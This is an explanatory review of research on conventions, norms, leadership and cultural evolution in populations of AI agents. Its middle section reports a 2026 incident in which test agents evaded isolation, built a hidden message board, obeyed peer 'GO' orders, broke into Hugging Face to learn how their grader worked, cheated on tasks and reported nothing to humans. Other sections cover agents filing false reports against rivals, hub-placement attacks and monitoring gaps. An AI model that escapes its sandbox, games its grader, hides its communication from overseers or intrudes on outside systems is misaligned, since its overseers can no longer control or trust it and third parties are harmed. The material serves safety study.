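The critical mass, the share of committed agents needed to make the rest switch, ranged from 2% to 67%. A similar experiment with people had put it at about 25%. Populations running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The thresholds are rough because each rests on ten runs, or only three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. The evidence of bias in Claude is also weak, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. But the differences between models are much too large to be noise, so there is no single tipping point that operators could use for all agents.

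### Do the agents just know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models were trained on the literature about coordination games and may be reproducing its results. They gave 14 models the rules, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled anything in social science. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice that has worked. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

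In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models believed they were playing against one partner. If every agent had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. An agent also can't predict which letter will win just from knowing the game, and that knowledge doesn't explain why a few stubborn agents can reverse an established choice.

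The reply is convincing about which convention wins and how it is overturned. But the agents' readiness to coordinate may well come from training, and it certainly comes in part from the points they receive for matching, as Anagnou and Salge argue. An experiment that rewards agents for matching can show that they can sustain a convention, but not which conventions they would form when a user merely asks them to "get a good deal".

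Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, removed the points altogether, and groups running GPT-4o still agreed on a name. Tanaka's model of the process gives each agent a set of probabilities, *x*, over the possible names. A speaker utters one name drawn from its own probabilities, and the listener moves part of the way towards it:

*x*′ = (1 − α)*x* + α*y*

Here *y* is the name the listener heard and α is how strongly it adapts. If α is 0.2, a listener evenly split between "Dog" and "Cat" that hears "Cat" moves to 60% for "Cat", and is then more likely to say "Cat" itself. Agents that could share their whole set of probabilities would stay undecided if they began undecided. The agents here have to say one word, and the listener adapts to that word even if the speaker chose it arbitrarily. Agreement among agents is therefore poor evidence that they had a reason for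 it.

### Bigger groups and uneven networks

In Tanaka's experiments, groups of eight agents settled on either name more or less by chance, while a slight leaning towards "Cat" led groups of 800 to choose it every time. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had found the same pattern in the rewarded game. They recorded how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run directly. With eleven pairs of words taken from a test of social stereotypes, interaction could strengthen a single agent's preference, reverse it, or create one where there had been none. Agents running Llama preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but populations of six or more tended towards "gay".

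Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A small trial can therefore mislead an operator by making the outcome look uncertain when it is fixed at full scale, or by suggesting the wrong outcome.

*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games in seven model families. When different models from the same family played together, the stronger model's convention took over. Larger models held more firmly to whatever the majority of their memory favoured. If this carries over to real tasks, a company that puts the strongest agents into a shared environment will tend to set that environment's conventions without trying to.

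In all these games, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks where each could interact only with its neighbours. On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 35% when the committed agents had the fewest links, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they had the most links.

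Limiting contact often made conventions more fragile even without targeting. With the model Phi-4, the median share needed to displace the stronger word was 29% when all agents could meet and 13% when each had only four partners. With Llama, the share rose from 24% to 31%. Passaro and colleagues note that such an attack needs only ordinary agents in the right places that never change their minds, without any malicious messages or compromised agents.

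### A shared list of wrongs

Conventions such as the letters of the alphabet need no policing, but norms against behaviour that benefits the individual do. In 2012, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast proposed a model of how groups enforce such norms through punishment. If a group reliably punishes certain acts, self-interested members will avoid them. The hard part is getting ordinary members to punish, and to punish the same acts. Punishment here includes criticism, refusing to cooperate and shutting someone out, as well as fines or force.

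Suppose an agent has held the shared file for an hour. If one other agent refuses to work with it and the remaining ten carry on as before, the one that refuses loses a useful partner and changes very little. If all of them refuse, the holder has a good reason to release the file. Each will therefore refuse only if it expects the others to, which requires them to agree on whether an hour is too long.

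Hadfield and Weingast use the term "classification institution" for whatever labels acts as punishable or not. It can be a court, a legislature, or an unwritten custom that newcomers have to infer from what gets punished. A group can't coordinate on two conflicting lists of punishable acts, so the institution has to produce a single list, and its rulings have to be clear, stable, general and impartial. Legal philosophers have long included these qualities in the rule of law as good in themselves, but in this model they matter because they let each member predict what the others will punish.

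On this account, every norm includes a convention, the shared expectation about whom to punish. The theory assumes only that members pursue their own interests and can anticipate each other, which makes it a natural candidate for AI agents. It is less settled on why members would punish others even when doing so is a burden. People may simply like punishing. Groups may also punish those who fail to punish, or members may punish to signal that they still support the order. The last two reasons could also apply to AI agents.

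Hadfield proposes that developers build agents with normative competence, the ability to notice a sanction, work out which act caused it and change their behavior. Fixed values from training can't replace this ability, because a community's norms are too numerous and too local, and they keep changing. She also proposes that societies build classification institutions that agents can read and that answer as fast as agents work. An agent that needed a shared file for an hour could then ask first whether that was allowed, and the agents waiting for the file would get the same answer.

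### Can agents learn a norm from its enforcement?

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija, Hadfield and colleagues (2026) tested agents for normative competence. A newcomer running a small model joined two established agents to debate difficult exam questions. The established agents followed a hidden rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, they answered only "No response." and withheld their reasoning, which lowered the newcomer's accuracy. The 48 rules were deliberately silly so that no agent could know them from training. Human groups also enforce many pointless rules, such as those on dress and greetings, which Wynn and colleagues consider important to keeping a social order stable.

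Newcomers given a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rules, even when they used a leading model. They did much better when Wynn and colleagues added a separate component that inferred the rule and edited each message to follow it, but success still varied widely with the kind of rule and the model.

In a further test, the established agents had some meaningless habits as well as the real rule, and the newcomers copied both. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer described it as also requiring a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomers that followed the rule best also copied the greatest number of irrelevant habits, and a penalty for unnecessary copying did not stop them.

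A newcomer that copies everything is never punished, and the absence of punishment is hard to learn from, so it has little reason to find out which habits matter. It could find out by dropping one habit at a time and watching for a reaction, which is roughly what normative competence requires. Copying everything matters little when the habits are harmless, but it would be worse in a workplace where agents had picked up a bad practice alongside a sound rule.

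Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, went a step further and had agents write the norms themselves. The agents shared a resource that regrows, and nobody told them how their actions affected their long-run gains. In each round an agent chose how hard to harvest, saw how some of the others had fared, and could punish one of them. Each agent then proposed a norm in a sentence, and all of them voted. The winning sentence went to everyone for the next round. An agent's wealth, *P*, changed as follows:

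*P*(next) = *P* + harvest − consumption − γ*B* − β*V*

*B* is 1 if the agent punished somebody and 0 if not, and *V* is 1 if somebody punished the agent. The agent therefore loses γ when it punishes somebody and β when somebody punishes it.

Gupta and colleagues first tested the design with simple programmed agents, whose cooperation faded once the researchers switched punishment off, as it does among people. With language models, punishment and learning from others could produce cooperation, but models differed systematically in how well they sustained it and in the norms they formed. The researchers supplied the vote, so the experiment doesn't quite show norms emerging by themselves. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the researchers gave the agents a classification institution and let them decide its content.

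### Could such norms govern agents?

Norms among agents are attractive because no operator can write a rule for every case in which agents interfere with each other, and agents that corrected each other would spare people much of the work of monitoring them.

But a norm can be stable without being good. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, whatever its other effects. Anagnou and Salge describe simulated markets in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to start a temporary price war whenever one of them undercut the rest. This arrangement worked well for the sellers, but buyers paid more. They also describe an experiment with language-model agents prompted to be bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated and punished those that tried to punish cheating.

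A defender of emergent norms can answer that people should write the list of wrongs and leave only the enforcement to agents. That is sensible, but it means giving up the idea that emergent norms are enough. It also doesn't solve the problem of agents enforcing additional norms that aren't on the list.

Because a few committed agents can easily overturn a convention, an operator that discovered a harmful one could shift it by placing a few stubborn agents at the hubs, without retraining anything. An attacker could do the same, though the operator may have the advantage of a map of which agents deal with each other. The naming-game studies measured only conventions, where an agent that departs alone loses points. A norm against keeping the file might be harder to overturn, because agents punish those who break it, or easier, because agents can gain by breaking it.

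Punishment also requires that the agent have something to lose. People fear losing their income, freedom and reputation. A language model has no body to maintain, and an agent that will exist for only an hour has no use for a reputation. Anagnou and Salge reply that it is enough for an agent to act as if something were at stake. Instructions can give it such a stake, and training on human writing seems to give it others. They cite a study by Bito and colleagues (2026), in which models voted after hearing their peers argue for the other side. Five of the six models gave way to social pressure, such as from a named ballot or a vote that counts in a performance review.

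So agents respond to the prospect of being judged. It is unclear whether that response is strong enough to outweigh a real gain, and this probably differs between models and prompts. A sanction may work better on the people behind the agent, who lose money when other agents refuse to deal with it.

Agents can also misuse enforcement to remove their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated competing marketers, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Every agent knew the norms and could report a violation, and a report removed the accused agent. Half of the agents had extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the task. Among the marketers and chatbots, these agents filed false reports against their rivals, and honest agents disappeared nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, the same agents reported mostly truthfully, because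 a neighbour that overfished was taking their fish. Peer enforcement seems more reliable when a violation hurts the agent that reports it than when the accuser gains from any rival's removal.

Ye and Steinhardt's remedy was to score each agent's reliability over time and give repeated false reports increasing weight. Their best version caught the same share of dishonest agents as the simple one while removing honest agents at half the rate, though no version was best in every setting. The scores must be stored where the agents can't alter them, so the platform's owner again decides whom to believe.

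## Leaders and authority that nobody appointed

In the experiments on norms, researchers decided which agents could punish, report or vote. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart started giving each other orders, and many complied, although nobody had put any of them in charge. Press reports soon called the agents a swarm, a quasi-government and a hive mind. Whether any of those terms fits depends on distinctions that are easy to miss.

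### What it takes to be in charge

The agents that share a file coordinate if each fits its edits around the others', which doesn't require a leader. One of them leads if it largely decides what the others work on, perhaps because it knows the code best. It has authority if the others treat its directions as reasons to act, whether or not the directions look sensible. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such reasons content-independent, because someone who obeys an order to wait would have had the same reason to obey an order to start. An agent that tries a suggestion and adopts it because it works is only taking advice.

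Authority in this sense is a fact about behaviour, while legitimacy is whether that authority is rightful. A confidence trickster who poses as a bank's manager may have authority over the staff, but he has no legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber instead used "legitimacy" to mean the followers' belief that they ought to obey. Even perfect obedience is evidence only of authority, because agents could act on such a belief when the source they obey has no right to direct them.

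The group may itself be an agent. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that any agent needs representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to process both and act on them. It must also be at least roughly rational, so that its beliefs respond to evidence, its attitudes fit together and its actions follow from them. A group is an agent if it meets these conditions as a whole.

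Adding up the members' opinions is not enough. Suppose three agents agree to release some code only if it works and is safe.

| | Does it work? | Is it safe? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's views are consistent, but majorities hold that the code works, that it is safe and that it should not be released. To act as one agent, the group needs a procedure for resolving such conflicts. It could vote only on the first two questions and derive the third answer from those results, but it would then release code that most members wanted to hold back. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent's attitudes can differ from those of its members.

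### How the July agents organised themselves

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. The agents evaded the restrictions on contact and internet access and set up a shared message board. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

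METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the AI-testing organisation's staff with Greenblatt, reconstructs what followed. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these 700 hoped to find out there how the test's automated grader worked. They believed it read the record of each run and rejected answers obtained by cheating, but the grader OpenAI used did not check for this.

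An agent that took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task started the main board with a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After about ten hours, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder posted its notes for the newcomer, reasoning that it "can take over research", and the newcomer continued the work as its successor.

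The successor sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that they made up roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, falling from closer to 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them, and nine of 30 agents sampled at random had at some point received work that started with it. Other agents were the main coordinators of the intrusion, including JAN183411, which had made one of the decisive breakthroughs.

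The agents also developed signals for managing what they shared. They used "owner" for the agent in charge of a resource, HOLD to tell others to wait, VETO to block a proposed step, and STOP to call a halt. One team had a file that only its owner, B, was supposed to write. When the file disappeared and B did not answer, a teammate, D, hesitated to replace it and looked up what another agent had done in a similar case. D then announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody vetoed. B later returned, thanked D for taking over and held back its own changes to the file.

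Other attempts to keep order failed. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead. Another put a HOLD on shared work but found that somebody had overwritten it anyway. Agents faced no penalty for ignoring these signals, so the signals worked only while agents chose to respect them.

### Obedience, sacrifice and refusal

OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but recognised that it should not harm outside infrastructure and paused. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, reasoning "GO authorization arrived!" The message contained nothing new about whether the action was allowed, so this is about as clear a case of authority as one could find in a log. The authority was just as clearly illegitimate, because the agent that posted GO had no more right to approve the intrusion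 than the one that paused.

The agents' sacrifices are harder to interpret. Some ran tests likely to end their own runs so that others could learn from the results. After one volunteer announced such a test and was never heard from again, the others warned everyone not to repeat it. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part because "We should obey collective", then tried to delay for two hours. It decided to go ahead after another agent urged it to honour its commitment, though METR did not confirm that it followed through. Its reasons included fairness, the value of the result to others and its own poor chances, so obedience was only part of the explanation.

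Many of the agents that volunteered to make the sacrifice thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer to their task by cheating and expected the grader to disqualify them. They were wrong, and could have passed by submitting that answer. Nobody on the board was in a position to correct the mistake.

Most agents seem to have joined the intrusion because they expected it to help with their own tasks, rather than because they were ordered to. METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 participants that joined at the busiest time, allowing several motives each. The labelling agents found an interest in the grader in 97 cases, an assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers or strengthen the group in 21. If the labels are roughly right, leaders mainly affected what each participant did after joining.

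Some agents refused to join the intrusion, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling it "clearly unethical". But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the intrusion began did join. Another agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited its peers to consent or veto. It dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. The objection came from a handle also used by an agent that had helped open the way into Hugging Face.

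No agent told a human, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, some saw no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

### How reliable the account is

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read, and left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents under investigation had run on the same model. The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR warns that the analysts may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, and it cannot rule out that the analysts misled it deliberately.

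OpenAI also set the period under review, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential material. The review left out message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who objects that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. METR admits it thought about this when negotiating the text, but stands by its conclusions.

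The roles and signals are well supported because they appear in the messages. The share of assignments is much less certain because it compares two different ways of classifying messages. The motives are the least certain because the reasons an agent wrote down may not be what caused it to act.

### The wiki agents had no known leaders

A useful comparison is the group of agents that passed each other answers on a public wiki, whose naming habits De Marzo and colleagues analysed. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and classes them as a separate group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to Nolan, they used the site for about two months. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. OpenAI confirmed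 the incident only after Reuters reported it.

In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) finds shared conventions in both incidents, but documented leadership and self-sacrifice only in the July one. One possible reason is that the wiki agents lasted about an hour, too short a time to hand out work and collect the results, whereas some of the July agents ran for days. The difference may also lie in the evidence, since the wiki's public edits leave out the agents' private reasoning. Both groups came from one developer, so they are not independent examples of how agents in general behave.

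### What training and the task leave unexplained

Much of what happened in July can be explained without social theory. Agents that are copies of one model, with similar tasks and tools, tend to have the same ideas. Two of them apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, within about five hours of each other. METR suggests that agents understood each other's cryptic messages because they had so much in common. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together, and found that severe cases became more frequent as a training run went on.

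Simon, who studied communication in emergencies before turning to AI, interprets the July agents' behavior using disaster sociology. When people lose their usual means of communication, they gather on whatever channel still works, form new groups and improvise rules. During the 2013 siege of the Westgate mall in Nairobi, people on Twitter started with competing hashtags and moved to a single hashtag after responders had coordinated. On this view, the July agents improvised a way to talk to each other because they had a pressing task and no approved channel.

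This reading helps predict where such organisation will appear. It suggests that Moltbook's agents produced so little of it because they shared no task that mattered. But needing to organise is not enough. Simon cites Silo-Bench, a test in which agents can succeed only by pooling what each of them knows. In more than 1,600 runs, the agents communicated actively but failed to combine their information, and groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest tasks.

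The disaster comparison is weaker as an explanation of the agents' behaviour. People in a disaster have lost a channel they used to have, while OpenAI deliberately gave these agents none. Simon accepts that the behaviour may have come from training and claims only that the concepts describe it well. An operator deciding whether to change the training or the task would also need to know what caused the behaviour.

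Simon's most useful contribution is to separate coordinating well from having accurate beliefs and from staying within authorised limits. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents posted cryptographic keys, and the group sent 429 signed messages. A signature could help show who sent an order, but not whether the order was permitted or whether the grader really read the records. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, proposes that such agents may be forming tribes instead of swarms. Simon found no evidence that the agents' conventions expressed solidarity, as hashtags can among people, which counts somewhat against Morris's proposal.

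*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) analyzes authority as "self-transcendence", a structure in which agents together produce an order that then constrains them as if it came from outside. This resembles a social fact, but the emphasis is on agents citing the order as a reason for what they do. Grinbaum distinguishes the message board, which is only storage, from "the Board", the roles, projects and commitments that the agents built up by using it. The Board could continue to direct later agents even after individual coordinators disappeared.

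A simpler explanation is that language models follow instructions, and these did not reliably check where an instruction came from. That would explain the agent that obeyed GO, but it explains less well D, which followed a precedent set on the board, or KAM1196A, whose peer held it to an earlier promise. Training may have taught the agents to respect precedents and promises in general, but this precedent and this promise came from the group's own history.

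The evidence on whether the Board outlasts its leaders is mixed. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the intrusion's main coordinators, and activity then fell sharply. This does not show that the leaders were essential, because many of their followers stopped too. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the first group's practice of signing messages, so at least some of the order survived.

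*NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, asks how near-identical agents came to have leaders and calls the result a "Big Man polity", a comparison taken from anthropology. Marshall Sahlins wrote in 1963 that a Melanesian big man holds no office and wins followers by generosity and persuasion, so he has to keep earning his position. A Polynesian chief, by contrast, holds a rank that exists before he fills it.

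The comparison to a big man fits the successor's falling share of assignments and JAN183411, which became a coordinator by achieving something useful. It fits the handover less well, since a big man's following usually breaks up when he dies, whereas the founder passed on its work in a file. Policy Tensor also overstates the successor's position by saying it led the whole swarm. Still, the question of why one agent led is a good one, because the training they all shared cannot explain it. The most likely explanation is that the successor had a large budget and received the founder's notes early, and another copy in its place might have done much the same. Researchers could test this by giving the notes and the budget to different copies.

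The group is not an agent in List and Pettit's sense under any of the readings. The agents had a common goal and a widely shared picture of the grader, and they sometimes revised their theories when others posted counterexamples. But the group's membership kept changing, and it had no procedure for settling what it believed or would do. Grinbaum accepts that the Board falls short of corporate agency. The small team that included B and D came closer because it had an agreed owner, precedents and a way of approving exceptions. OpenAI therefore had no collective agent to negotiate with or persuade, and stopping the group meant stopping its members or closing what they shared.

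### Isolate, watch or open a channel

The most direct response is to isolate agents better. Agents that cannot reach each other cannot organise, and an agent that doesn't need the others loses nothing by being isolated. But OpenAI had already meant to isolate these agents, and software they all used gave them a way round that. Blocking one route may also just move their communication to another. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers later found the wiki agents' activity on other sites, where the agents had tried many approaches. Import AI (2026) expects agents to create their own communication systems more often as they become more capable. Isolation also rules out useful teamwork, such as the Navier–Stokes effort.

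Monitoring can catch what isolation misses, but only if someone acts on the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 27 June led staff to an improvised message board, and that they decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed message-board activity in late May, and that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this second claim in hindsight, after tuning the monitor to what went wrong. According to Nolan, its newer model Astra also reveals less about possible misbehaviour in its reasoning, which makes such monitoring less dependable.

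A third response is to give agents an approved channel that people can read, and a way to reach a human who can answer. An agent that doubts an order or has an impossible task could then ask a person instead of relying on its peers. A few reports could be enough to alert an operator. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.5% chance of reporting and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But copies of one model don't decide independently, and the July agents rarely thought of reporting and did not look for a way to do so. A channel would probably do little unless developers also trained agents to use it.

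Agents might use an approved channel to collude, or more practice at teamwork might make them seek each other out where they shouldn't. The second risk is real if OpenAI is right about where the behaviour came from. It is a reason to train agents to tell permitted contact from forbidden contact. They will have to make that distinction anyway if companies want them to work in teams.

OpenAI says it has introduced or begun work on several changes:

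- It is running agents in more isolated environments and has tightened controls on internet access.
- It requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation where models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools.
- It is rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
- It is training them to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task even when peers are persuasive.
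- It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve a restart.

These changes combine isolation and monitoring with training. Rewarding agents for stopping may matter most, since agents with impossible tasks started the board. OpenAI also found over 100 times fewer attempts to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when it ran a model with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The company does not describe a dedicated route for reporting other agents. An agent trained to distrust unauthorised instructions has to guess which ones are authorised unless it can check who is entitled to give them, and a signature from a peer would not help.

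For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

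## How behaviour is inherited and selected in agent populations

The agent that founded the July message board left its notes to a successor, and a later group of agents took over the practice of signing messages. In both cases a way of working survived the agents that started it. The theory of cultural evolution is an attempt to explain which ways of working survive like this and which die out. Culture here means any information that individuals pick up from each other and that can affect what they do.

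### Variation, inheritance and selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions under which any population evolves by natural selection, whether or not its members have genes. The members must differ, they must pass on their differences, and some differences must spread more than others. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) argues that populations of language-model agents meet these conditions.

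A company's coding agents may all run the same model and still behave differently, because they have different instructions, memories and "skills" (files that describe how to do a particular job). An agent inherits behaviour when somebody copies another agent's instructions into it, or when it loads a memory or reads a note that another agent wrote. Selection is any process that determines which of these files stay in use. For example, the company may keep the set-ups that finish the most tasks, customers may switch to a rival's agents, and agents may follow some notes and ignore others.

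An animal inherits its genes from its parents, but an agent can inherit behaviour from any other agent by taking a file from it. People or agents often redesign the file in the process.

Learning within one agent becomes cultural evolution only when other agents inherit what it learned. An agent that notices halfway through a job that a test is unreliable may start running it twice, but other agents won't inherit the habit until the first one writes it down where they will read it. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call a memory heritable if it lasts long enough for a system to reload it, shapes behaviour, and can reach other agents, sessions or versions. Retraining differs from both processes because a developer can change every copy of a model at once, without any agent leaving more copies than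 another.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price devised an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from changes during copying. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + ⟨wΔz⟩

Here z measures some trait of an agent, and Δz̄ is the change in the average of z from one round of copying to the next. An agent's w is the number of copies it leaves, divided by the population average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The transmission term, ⟨wΔz⟩, is the average change in z from an agent to its copies, weighted by w.

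Suppose half of the company's agents are reckless and skip the tests before they submit code. They finish sooner, so the company makes 1.5 copies of each reckless agent for every copy of a cautious one. Let z be 1 for a reckless agent and 0 for a cautious one. The average agent leaves 1.25 copies, so w is 1.2 for the reckless and 0.8 for the cautious. A covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

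Cov(w, z) = (0.5 × 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0) − (1 × 0.5) = 0.1

The copies behave exactly like their originals, so the transmission term is zero and the reckless share rises from 50% to 60%. In the next round the selection term is about 0.092, which raises the share to about 69%. After ten rounds the share is 98%. No agent has changed its behaviour, so testing the same agent every day would not have revealed the change in the population.

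If the company reviews instructions as it copies them and makes one reckless copy in ten cautious, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1), or −0.06. The reckless share then rises only to 54% in the first round and eventually levels off at 70%. The review would have to correct more than a third of reckless copies to eliminate recklessness.

The equation separates the effects of selection from those of copying, but it doesn't explain why the company prefers the reckless agents. It still helps an investigator whose agents are getting worse, because the remedy depends on whether bad agents are copied more often or copying makes good agents worse.

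### The donor game

The best-known experiment on cultural evolution among language-model agents leaves this question open. Vallinder and Hughes ran it in 2024 on models that are now old. Twelve agents began with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round a program paired the agents, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, which received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so the recipient could never repay the donor. The donor saw what the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. Giving therefore benefited the donor only if other agents rewarded those who gave, which economists call indirect reciprocity.

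After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again, for ten generations in all. Each model played five such runs. In a second version, donors could also punish a recipient by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

| Model | Average wealth over the generations | Change in the share donated per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, where allowed |
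|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose strongly in three of five runs | +4.35% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then crashed | +1.23% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | −1.65% | 1.65% |

Punishment made the Claude groups richer and the Gemini groups poorer. In the three Claude runs that succeeded, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups whose initial giving is below some threshold are bound to fail, though five runs are very little evidence for one.

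New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The trend may therefore have come mostly from how each model rewrites advice, which belongs to the transmission term, rather than from which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes say they could not rule this out. If this explanation is right, changing which GPT-4o agents survived would have done little to stop the decline.

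### Newer models and larger groups

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In simulated populations of 12, strategies that earned more left more copies until one of the three attitudes had taken over. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies won most often for the other two.

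Aggressive strategies did better when they started with eight of the 12 places and one move in ten went wrong at random. Under these conditions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies won up to 77% of the runs, not far above the 67% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, although GPT-4o, from the same developer, had done worst in the donor game. The games differ, but it seems hard to predict how a developer's next model will behave from how its last one did.

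Cooperation fared much worse in large groups than in small ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose assistants followed strategies that three models had written under either selfish or public-spirited instructions. Users occasionally compared results with another user chosen at random and tended to switch to the set-up that had earned more. When the assistants played in groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games, and welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the possible range. In groups of four, public-spirited instructions kept a 40% share in a game about contributing to a common fund, with welfare at 65%, and a 56% share in a game about a shared resource, with welfare at 91%. They kept only 18% in the third game, where the group had to gather enough contributions to avert a disaster.

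Willis and colleagues suggest that a few small groups contain only public-spirited agents by chance, do very well, and attract imitators. A simpler reason also applies in the common-fund game, where contributors lose less in small groups. The program doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group, so an agent that gives one unit has a net loss of half a unit in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64.

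The agents in these games also saw only how many others had cooperated, and could not reward or avoid particular agents. Players in pairs can do so, which probably explains much of the difference from Zúñiga Bolívar's result. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) works out when public gossip about who gave what would be enough to make self-interested agents donate.

### Selection between teams

The idea that successful groups can carry cooperation with them has its own version of the Price equation. With exact copying, and with w now standing for the plain number of copies, the change in the average is

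w̄Δz̄ = Cov_g(w_g, z_g) + E_g[Cov_i(w_i, z_i)]

The between-group term, Cov_g, shows whether groups with more of the trait grow faster. The within-group term averages the selection inside each group.

Suppose the company's agents work in two teams of ten, and that within each team, reckless agents leave 1.5 times as many copies as cautious ones. Clients notice that Team B's code keeps failing and move their work to Team A.

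| Reckless agents | Team A | Team B | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| After | 6 of 22 (27%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

Recklessness has grown in both teams but fallen in the company as a whole. The within-group term is +0.10 and the between-group term is −0.225. Dividing their sum, −0.125, by the average of 1.45 copies per agent gives a company-wide fall of about nine percentage points.

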